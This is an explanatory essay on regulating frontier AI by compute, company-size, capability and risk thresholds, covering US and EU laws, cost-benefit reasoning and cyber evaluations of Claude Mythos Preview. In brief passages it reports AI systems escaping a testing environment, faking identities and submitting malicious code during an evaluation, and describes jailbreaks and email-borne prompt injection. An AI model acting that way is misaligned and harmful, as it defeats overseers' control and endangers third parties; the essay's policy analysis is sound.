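# Regulating Frontier AI by Capability Thresholds: The Case, the Aviation Analogy and the Objections

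## What threshold-based regulation of AI means

Threshold-based regulation of artificial intelligence puts extra duties on an AI model, or on the company that builds it, once some measure passes a set level. The threshold can be based on the amount of computation that went into the model, the size of the company, a dangerous ability found in testing, or an estimate of how likely the model is to cause serious harm. The European Union and a few US states already have rules of this kind, most of them fairly mild. Several proposals in the US Congress would go much further.

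The rules apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, counted seven of them in May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, but the list changes with each new release. Defining these models by capability alone leaves whether they are dangerous to be determined, while some writers include danger in the definition. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, used the term for highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" deliberately, because many of the precautions they proposed have to start before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous.

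### How developers train and release a frontier model

Developers first train a model on a very large collection of text and computer code. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the developer compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's weights to make the next prediction slightly better. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. After enough repetitions, the model can translate, write programs and answer chemistry questions, though nobody set out to teach it each skill separately. A further stage, post-training, makes the model follow instructions and refuse some requests. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that training the most capable systems takes months and uses a large fraction of a company's computing power, so only a few companies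 could do it, and only once or twice a year.

A company can release a model by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting the public use it through a chatbot, or by letting other firms' software send requests to it. It can also publish the weights, after which anyone can copy and alter the model and the developer cannot recall it. Things can also go wrong before release, while the company's own staff are using the model, and a rule that applied only from the day of release would come too late for such cases. For example, Representative Erin Houchin said in a July 2026 press release, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had that week broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was never supposed to touch.

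The same ability often serves harmless and harmful ends. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank patch its systems or help a criminal break into them, and the request may look much the same in both cases. Sexton reports that by the spring of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had models so good at finding flaws that they limited access to selected organisations, to speed up patching. An older example comes from chemistry and involves a narrow system rather than a frontier model. Researchers set a drug-discovery program to find the most toxic molecules it could, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues recount this case, but they are more hopeful about software, where they think defenders could gain more than attackers if they find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

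Technologies are usually regulated by their uses, which is awkward for a general-purpose model because it has no single use to inspect. Much of the EU's AI Act regulates uses. It bans some, such as systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people, and regulates others as "high-risk". The Act therefore has a separate category for the most capable general-purpose models, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains. Rules for frontier models, in turn, do little about scams, deepfakes or discrimination, which don't require a frontier model.

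### Four kinds of threshold

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. (The similar abbreviation FLOPS refers to a chip's speed in operations per second.) By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train and its successor GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as much. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP and the EU's is 10^25, so GPT-4 would be above the EU's threshold but below California's.

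A developer-size threshold similarly sorts companies by their revenue or research spending. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York uses the same figure, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A small laboratory that trained a model past 10^26 FLOP would still have to give California a basic report on it, but would not have to publish a full safety plan.

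A capability threshold is a specified dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or duties once a model has it. One candidate, from a list by Anderljung and colleagues, is the ability to enable a non-expert to design and make a new biological weapon. Finding out whether a model has reached a threshold requires a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model could help cause severe harm. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer might have to guard the weights more closely, block certain requests or withhold the model from release. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess such thresholds, but lets them choose the thresholds themselves.

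A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that society, or a regulator, will accept. SB 53 defines the severity of a "catastrophic risk" as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It describes the likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". A complete risk threshold would also put a number on likelihood, for instance by requiring that the chance of such an incident stay below one in 100,000 per year (an invented figure). Risk thresholds differ from capability thresholds because risk also depends on circumstances around the model, such as its safeguards and users. If two models are equally able to help a would-be poisoner, the one with good safeguards and few malicious users may pose much less risk.

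Compute and developer size, then, determine whom the rules cover, while capability and risk determine how strict the rules are. Real laws blur this division a little. The European Commission can place a model in the stricter category because of its capabilities, even if the model falls below the compute threshold. Belfield concedes that tying scrutiny to capabilities and risks would be more direct, but developers and governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. A developer can estimate compute in advance, although compute is a rough proxy for capability, which is itself a rough proxy for risk.

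### Forms of oversight, from weakest to strongest

A threshold determines when a rule applies, but not how strict the rule is. The rule may impose almost no burden or may prohibit a product altogether. From least to most strict, the main forms are voluntary commitments, transparency rules, mandatory testing, approval regulation and prohibition.

Voluntary commitments are promises without a legal penalty. The UK government published one set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a means of enforcing it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have at least agreed to a deadline of 31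 December for hiring external auditors, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

A transparency rule requires developers to disclose their tests, safety plans and incidents, but they don't need anyone's approval to release a model. Under SB 53, the standard example, a large developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. These disclosure duties do not stop the company from releasing a new model whose published assessment is alarming. Supporters see this as a first stage. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the approach as building an evidence base for later regulation without halting the technology's development.

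Under mandatory testing, developers don't decide whether to test their models, and sometimes they don't do the testing themselves. Government staff may do it, or an independent evaluator, a body outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its risk assessment. A 2026 Illinois law goes partway by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party each year, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the job as auditing the company's compliance, which is different from testing its models.

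Testing is more effective when somebody can act on a bad result, for example by blocking the model's release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give the federal government this power. Under such a system, developers can release a model unless officials intervene.

Under approval regulation, or licensing, the developer may not release a model until a regulator accepts evidence that it is safe. Delay then hurts the company, whereas under a blocking power it helps the company. Aviation works this way, since the authority must approve an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. For AI, the evidence could be a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, which operators of nuclear power plants already have to produce. Belfield suggests that a regulator who is not convinced could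 order more tests, more safeguards or further training. He also suggests requiring approval before a large training run begins, much as some governments do for rocket launches and high-risk biological experiments.

Prohibition removes the question of evidence. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

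Practice does not always match the law. Duball describes the Trump administration's policy in September 2026 as self-regulation, the bottom rung. Two months later, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate licensing bill would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing, which would place its policy near the top. Both descriptions may be fair, since an administration can pressure companies without a statute. But a company facing informal pressure has no written standard to meet and no clear route of appeal.

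### From the licensing proposals of 2023 to the bills of 2026

Governments have moved along this scale in both directions within a few years.

- In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues listed licensing among the ways to enforce safety standards for frontier models. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among the authors, so the worry about regulatory capture, the steering of a regulator toward the interests of the firms it oversees, is as old as the proposal.
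- In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties for developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
- In 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP belongs in its stricter category.
- In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.
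- In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the disclosure and dropped the bar on release.
- In December 2025 New York's governor signed the RAISE Act; amendments of March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).
- On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require yearly independent audits.
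- On 23 July 2026 members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives, with audits, incident reports and some preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.
- On 19 November 2026 three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would set federal safety requirements and, in the words of Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), serve as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.
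- On 3 December 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, the licensing bill.

The sponsors of the three federal proposals disagree about who should do the testing and whether approval must come before release. But Hashim and colleagues point out that by early December, after revisions to the FRONTIER Act, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. None of the three has become law. Anyone choosing among them must first decide whether crossing a threshold should bring binding oversight at all, when the thresholds are rough and the tests can miss what they are meant to detect.

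## The argument for regulating before the rules can be made precise

Most supporters of early regulation concede that nobody can yet write precise rules for frontier models. They argue that the danger may arrive before anyone knows enough to write them, so it is better to have rough rules now than to wait for good ones that come too late. This argument depends on some premises about the technology and the companies that build it, and on the easily overlooked premise that rough rules would reduce the danger.

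### The premises

Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a model's overall error rate falls fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills can improve suddenly. Their examples are harmless, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, and some researchers dispute whether the jumps are real. But models also gain abilities after release. Users discovered that models solve more problems when told to reason step by step, and developers connect old models to new tools. Nobody can test for everything a general-purpose model might do, so a company can release a model in good faith and find out later that it is dangerous.

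Released models are also hard to make safe. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse. An attacker can hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading the inbox to send out the owner's private data. It is even harder to guard against an ability that nobody has discovered yet.

Models also spread beyond their developers. Running a model costs far less than training one, so many more people can misuse a frontier model than can build one. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. A team at Stanford then used LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT for less than $600. Anderljung and colleagues regard open release as generally a public good and would hold back only models with potentially dangerous abilities, until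 developers can release them safely.

Supporters add a fourth, economic premise, which is that developers do not bear the full cost of a disaster. A company worth $100 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay for a tenth of it at most. Fear for its reputation may keep a company careful, but only if people can trace the harm back to its product. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who oppose licensing AI models, compare transport with social media on this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They write that the maker's fault is usually fairly clear after a transport accident, whereas researchers still argue about what harm social media does, and the market did not produce safe social media products. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

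Finally, a government can watch, learn from a reversible mistake and repair the damage, but it cannot undo mass deaths or a leak of model weights. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and quoted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, warns that waiting for stronger evidence could make mitigation impossible if AI abilities leap ahead. In the same passage, the report says that early measures based on limited evidence might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary.

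### A break-even calculation

All of this could be true and a particular law could still be a waste of money. Suppose that rules for frontier models cost $2 billion a year and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. (Every figure in this calculation is invented for illustration.) The rules pay for themselves if

reduction in yearly probability × cost of the catastrophe > yearly cost of the rules.

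The rules therefore break even if they reduce the yearly probability of a catastrophe by $2 billion divided by $1 trillion, which is 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. If the probability is 1%, they need only cut it to 0.8%, so they could fail to prevent four catastrophes out of five and still break even. But they can't break even if the probability starts below 0.2%. At 0.1%, even perfect rules would prevent only $1 billion of expected harm a year, at a cost of $2 billion.

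The answer also depends on how the rules go wrong. The table assumes that the yearly probability is 1% without rules and that rules halve whatever part of the danger they cover.

| Case | Net cut in yearly probability | Expected harm avoided per year | Total cost per year | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules cover half the danger | 0.25 points | $2.5 billion | $2 billion | +$0.5 billion |
| Rules cover only a fifth of the danger | 0.10 points | $1 billion | $2 billion | −$1 billion |
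| Rules cover half, but false confidence adds 0.1 points of risk | 0.15 points | $1.5 billion | $2 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| Rules cover half, but block $3 billion of benefits | 0.25 points | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | −$2.5 billion |

False confidence could arise if, say, a power company stopped checking a model's work because a regulator had cleared the model. Higher stakes affect this failure differently from the other two. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the break-even reduction falls to 0.02 points, and rules that miss most of the danger or block some benefits become worthwhile again. But if false confidence causes rules to raise the total risk, higher stakes make those rules even worse.

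Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation altogether. An insurer can price car accidents because there have been many of them, and a poker player can calculate odds from the deck, but for AI catastrophes we have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. Forecasts are personal judgments and often differ by orders of magnitude. A break-even calculation requires slightly less than a forecast, since one need only judge whether the reduction would exceed 0.2 points. But when estimates vary that much, reasonable people will disagree about whether it would, so the calculation is more useful for locating their disagreement than for resolving it.

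They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This political objection counts heavily against a licensing law and much less against a duty to publish test results. It also weakens as doubters become more able to inspect the evidence of danger for themselves.

### The case for waiting

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among the people in it, and that no central authority can gather it all. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applies this point to AI. He writes that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, so their rules are often both ineffective and burdensome. The problem may be worse with frontier models, because a few companies hold much of the relevant knowledge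 and the rest does not exist yet.

Amodei also cites the Collingridge dilemma, according to which people can seldom foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Opponents of early rules can argue from this that regulators don't yet know what to regulate, while supporters can argue that waiting to find out would make the effects harder to manage.

The most concrete evidence for waiting comes from Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei reports that when the company commits itself to a rigid list of requirements for future models, requirements that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. The 95% figure seems to be an impression rather than a measurement, and it comes from a company that would have to comply with any law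 setting such requirements. Still, Amodei makes this admission in an essay that calls for binding rules, so it runs against his own case. Revising such a list would be much harder for a legislature than for Anthropic.

In the first row of the table, waiting two years would save $4 billion in costs but forgo $5 billion in avoided harm, a net loss of $1 billion. But suppose that acting at once leads the legislature to write the law in the second row, and that this law stays in force for twenty years. It would do $1.5 billion worse each year than the better law, or $30 billion worse in total. On these numbers, a short delay is well worth it if it prevents a bad list that would last for decades.

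The weak point in the case for waiting two years is the assumption that the legislature would learn what it needs to know in that time. Companies have no general reason to publish their failures, so a government that only waits may know little more at the end. That is a reason to require disclosure first. How easily the law can be changed also matters, because a mistake that an agency can correct within a year does far less harm than one that lasts for twenty.

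### How Amodei's position changed

Amodei has been on both sides of this argument. In 2024 the test case was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train and required their developers to carry out risk assessments, subject to outside audit, before using or releasing the models.

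In a letter to the Assembly on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood. Anthropic agreed that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a company over inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. The company argued that AI safety was too young a science for that, and that the state might be wrong about which precautions worked. It wanted developers to publish safety plans but decide the contents themselves. A developer would then share liability for a catastrophe if a poor plan had contributed to it.

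That proposal fits badly with the premises above. Liability after the event deters a company only up to what the company is worth, and it cannot undo irreversible harm. Anthropic did allow for the state to act against imminent catastrophic risks, but the state could do so only if someone noticed them in time.

The legislature adopted many of Anthropic's amendments and left out many others. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom again, in a letter this time signed by Amodei, saying that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain of this. The company estimated that serious misuse was perhaps one to three years away. It also said that prescriptive rules like those for aircraft and cars could make more sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years.

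Anthropic then backed transparency laws in California and New York in 2025 and in Illinois in early 2026. Amodei reasoned that disclosure would show which risks were real, and that legislators could then write rules aimed at those. He declared that stage over in his June 2026 essay on the AI exponential. "Now the risks are clearly here," he wrote, and he called for compulsory outside testing of models above a compute threshold, with the government able to block or reverse their release. Anthropic published a matching legislative framework. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, expected critics to say that the company was trying to lock in its own dominance.

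The timing is close to what Amodei had forecast, but the reason is different. In 2024 his condition for stricter rules was that the field had learned which precautions work. In 2026 his stated reason is that the danger has become visible, which can happen before anyone knows which precautions work. His new position answers the objection that the risks were hypothetical. It does much less to answer the objection that regulators may require the wrong things, which he repeats in a footnote to the same essay.

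### What Claude Mythos Preview showed

Amodei's main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, with access restricted through a programme called Project Glasswing. He writes that the model "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proves beyond doubt that AI models now have strategic consequences for nations.

In the primary account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. It was also much better than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 at writing exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. When they asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred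 attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when they reran the experiment. Engineers with no formal security training asked it for an attack in the evening and had one by morning.

Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do this. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, much as Anderljung and colleagues had warned three years earlier. But outsiders could not check most of the findings, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details.

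The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model had solved before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts a month later, and also completed a second network that the first version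 had failed to complete.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) probably gives the most careful independent estimate of how large a jump Mythos Preview made. The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits, and put the model seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. It was less sure about the model's advantage in finding flaws. Discoveries rose steeply that spring, but so did spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if people had used them as intensively. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms out of Mythos Preview. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, says it is "just not true" that the model finds flaws better than others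 do, and complains that Anthropic will not release its data.

So the evidence that AI can write exploits is strong, but its ability to find flaws is disputed. A capability arriving seven months ahead of a trend is a moderate surprise, enough to catch a legislature unprepared. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 reported cyberattacks involving AI in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. Greater press interest may explain part of the rise, because the database counts published reports. The evidence includes no catastrophe. In August, Sexton (2026) still described the catastrophic impacts, though not the abilities, as theoretical in *Check Before Launch*, a memo in favour of compulsory vetting.

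Amodei's claims about other dangers go further than this evidence. The essay says that biological risks may soon follow and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may not be far behind. Tests of hacking are little evidence of biological risk. The evidence that AI acting on its own is a risk has grown since October, when *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that a successor model had created fake identities and submitted malicious code to the software site GitHub during a government evaluation. Some security experts think Amodei has since overreached by predicting that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how it would work. But people can doubt that prediction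 and still want outside inspection, and several of the experts interviewed for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) also raised the lack of federal oversight and of truly independent review.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without any law requiring it to, so the episode does not show that a law would have made anyone safer. Supporters of regulation can answer that the next company may be less careful. Sexton adds that governments intervene even without a statute, and do it badly. On 12 June 2026, after another company found a jailbreak for Anthropic's Fable 5 and told officials, the US government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended the model worldwide. No systematic evaluation had found Fable 5 riskier than its rivals, and the government did not explain why it later lifted the restrictions. If governments improvise like this when they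 have no statute to follow, the case for waiting until rules can be made precise is somewhat weaker.

### Regulating uses instead of models

Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that law should mainly govern how people use AI, and that society should strengthen its defences at the points of attack. They reason that harm depends on context, which a model usually lacks. A persuasive email may be meant for marketing or for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords). Refusing all such requests would make a model useless to honest customers, while accepting them would help some thieves. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against phishing no matter who or what wrote the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to screen orders for synthetic DNA and control access to dangerous materials.

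They call this approach resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, which includes any law requiring a licence to build or distribute powerful AI. They argue that criminals can ignore licences and that the knowledge needed to build models is already widespread. Licensing would also leave fewer companies in the market, so a flaw in one popular model could expose everybody, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines that all ran Microsoft Windows.

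They returned to the subject in May 2026, after Mythos Preview, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is too abnormal for normal regulation. Their best example is encryption. The US government once feared what criminals would do with encryption, so it restricted exports of the technology and wanted a back door into private messages. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and commerce. They add that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so restrictions can gain only that much time.

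But a delay of even a few months may help defenders a good deal. By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had by then reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, and 97 of those flaws (about 6%) had a confirmed patch. The figure was bound to be low because the programme was only about six weeks old, but it still suggests that defenders need months, which is roughly what a delayed release can give them. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access might help in the short run and that testing before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that governments have so far done little to build the resilience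 the two recommend, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues pointed out another limitation of rules about uses. A regulator can inspect a hospital or a bank that uses AI but not a criminal gang, so the developer may be the last party in the chain that the law can reach. How much this matters depends on the danger. Software can be patched, and Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, after a transition that may be "tumultuous". Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage with biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can intervene at each of these points without regulating the model.

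The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to be transparent, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and they think these policies will help however AI develops. They oppose giving the government power to decide which models anyone may release. The use-based approach is therefore an objection to the strictest forms of regulation and is largely compatible with the lightest.

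### Which imperfections the argument survives

Some kinds of imprecision in a rule do little harm. If a threshold is somewhat too low, it covers some harmless models, and their developers file unnecessary reports. A rule that covers hacking but misses some other danger can still be worth having for the hacking, as in the first row of the table, where the rule leaves out half the danger. Vague wording is also tolerable if someone can make it more precise as evidence comes in.

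A milder rule can be less precise and still be worthwhile. To take another invented figure, a disclosure law that cost $100 million a year would break even if it reduced the risk by 0.01 percentage points, a twentieth of what the $2 billion regime needs. Licensing needs a stronger justification, because it can delay useful products and because a government certificate can make people less careful. The case for letting regulators block releases under imperfect rules therefore also depends on how good the tests are, and the tests are unreliable.

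The argument fails if the rules cover too little of the real danger to justify the burden they impose, as would happen if Amodei's 95% were written into law. It also fails if the benefits they block are worth more than the harm they prevent, or if the yearly risk was always below the break-even point. The worst rules are those that lead companies and the public to drop precautions that worked better, since these do damage even if they impose no burden. Any of these mistakes does far more harm if the law is hard to change. Sexton would make every decision to block or release a model time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible. That is sensible for a decision to block, but a decision to release can be reversed only while the developer holds the only copy of the weights.

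## Deciding who is covered: training compute and company size

Before a regulator can test a model or block its release, legislators have to say which models and companies the law covers. They need a measure that works early, ideally before training has finished, and that leaves little room for argument. Most have chosen training compute. The two most important thresholds are 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in California and New York (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). But compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, and some of the strongest evidence for that appeared in December 2026.

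### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (also called weights), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is roughly the number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, because the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

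Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's threshold but well under half of the American one, so the model falls into the EU's stricter category but outside the state laws.

The formula has to be applied carefully to some designs, such as models that use only part of their parameters for each token. A second method estimates training compute from the hardware. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so training Llama 3.1 would have taken 20,000 such chips ten weeks. In practice, chips spend some time waiting for data, and an estimate has to allow for that.

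Developers know these numbers, but outsiders often don't. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that companies increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, the two inputs to the formula. Our World in Data reports that about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Epoch AI infers the compute from a model's benchmark scores where it can. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size hardly matters for a model at 10^27 FLOP, but it could put a model at 8 × 10^25 FLOP on the wrong side of California's threshold.

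### Why legislators chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for using training compute as the measure. Its main argument is that compute is loosely correlated with ability. A model's error rate falls smoothly as compute grows, following what researchers call scaling laws, and models that predict text better also tend to do better at other tasks.

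The other reasons are practical. A large training run uses tens of thousands of chips, so the company has to plan it and knows roughly how much compute it will take. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, leaving out staff and experiments and assuming a rental price they call optimistic. A high enough threshold therefore spares universities and small firms without a special exemption. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model. A compute threshold is also harder to cheat than a capability test in one respect. A company could train a model to fail a particular test and lose little by it, but with a given training method, using less compute produces a weaker model.

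Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk" and conclude that a compute threshold should only be a first filter. When a model crosses it, the company should have to notify the regulator and examine the model closely, and the results should determine which safeguards are necessary. The company might have to take some precautions from the start, such as guarding the weights, but it should be able to drop them if the model turns out to be harmless.

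The EU's Digital Services Act also uses a threshold. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, without presuming that each one does harm. The AI Act takes a similar approach. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a company must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of crossing the training-compute threshold, or of learning that it has, and may then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

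A first filter does little damage if it catches a harmless model, but a dangerous model that it misses goes through none of the later steps.

### Where the lines are, and how many models cross them

Heim and Koessler distinguish three places to set the threshold. A threshold above the frontier covers only models larger than any that exist, whose abilities are the hardest to predict. President Biden's 2023 executive order took this approach. A threshold at the frontier also covers the best current models, so that a government can check what companies say about them. The EU chose this option. A threshold below the frontier adds a margin of safety but burdens many developers whose models will prove harmless.

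When Heim and Koessler wrote, the frontier lay between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. According to Our World in Data, Epoch AI's highest estimate of training compute is now about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. By the same reckoning, 10^26 has gone from above the frontier to its lower edge, and the EU's threshold is now below the frontier. Legislators did not choose either change. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, or tenfold roughly every nineteen months, so any fixed threshold covers more and more models.

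The table combines counts from Heim and Koessler with figures from three other sources. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted models at the end of 2024, and Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the numbers for the end of 2028. The other forecasts come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

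| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 1 officially reported, a few more estimated | None reported | Heim and Koessler |
| End of 2024 | About 20 | None known | Pistillo and Villalobos |
| Mid-2025 | 33, and 22 more uncertain | 2, one of them speculative | Epoch AI |
| Start of 2027 (forecast) | – | About 30 (10 to 80) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 | Kumar and Manning |
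| 2030 (forecast) | – | 235 (61 to 528) | Epoch AI |

There is no reliable count of the models now above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list stops in mid-2025, and in April Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to cross the EU's threshold within months. Epoch AI's forecasts also leave out obscure models and count all versions built on one training run as a single model. A law that treated each version as a new model would cover many more.

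A regulator can study each model if it has a dozen to examine, but if it has two hundred, it will need a far larger staff or spend much of its time on models that are no longer near the frontier.

### How the measure fails

Covering too many models is a nuisance, but missing dangerous ones is worse. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Pistillo and Villalobos quote Hooker's complaint that many improvements "are currently completely ignored by compute thresholds" because they add nothing to training FLOP. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the thresholds' purpose in existing laws, which is to identify models that deserve a closer look. That is a fair answer to the charge of imprecision, but a dangerous model below the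 threshold would still go unexamined.

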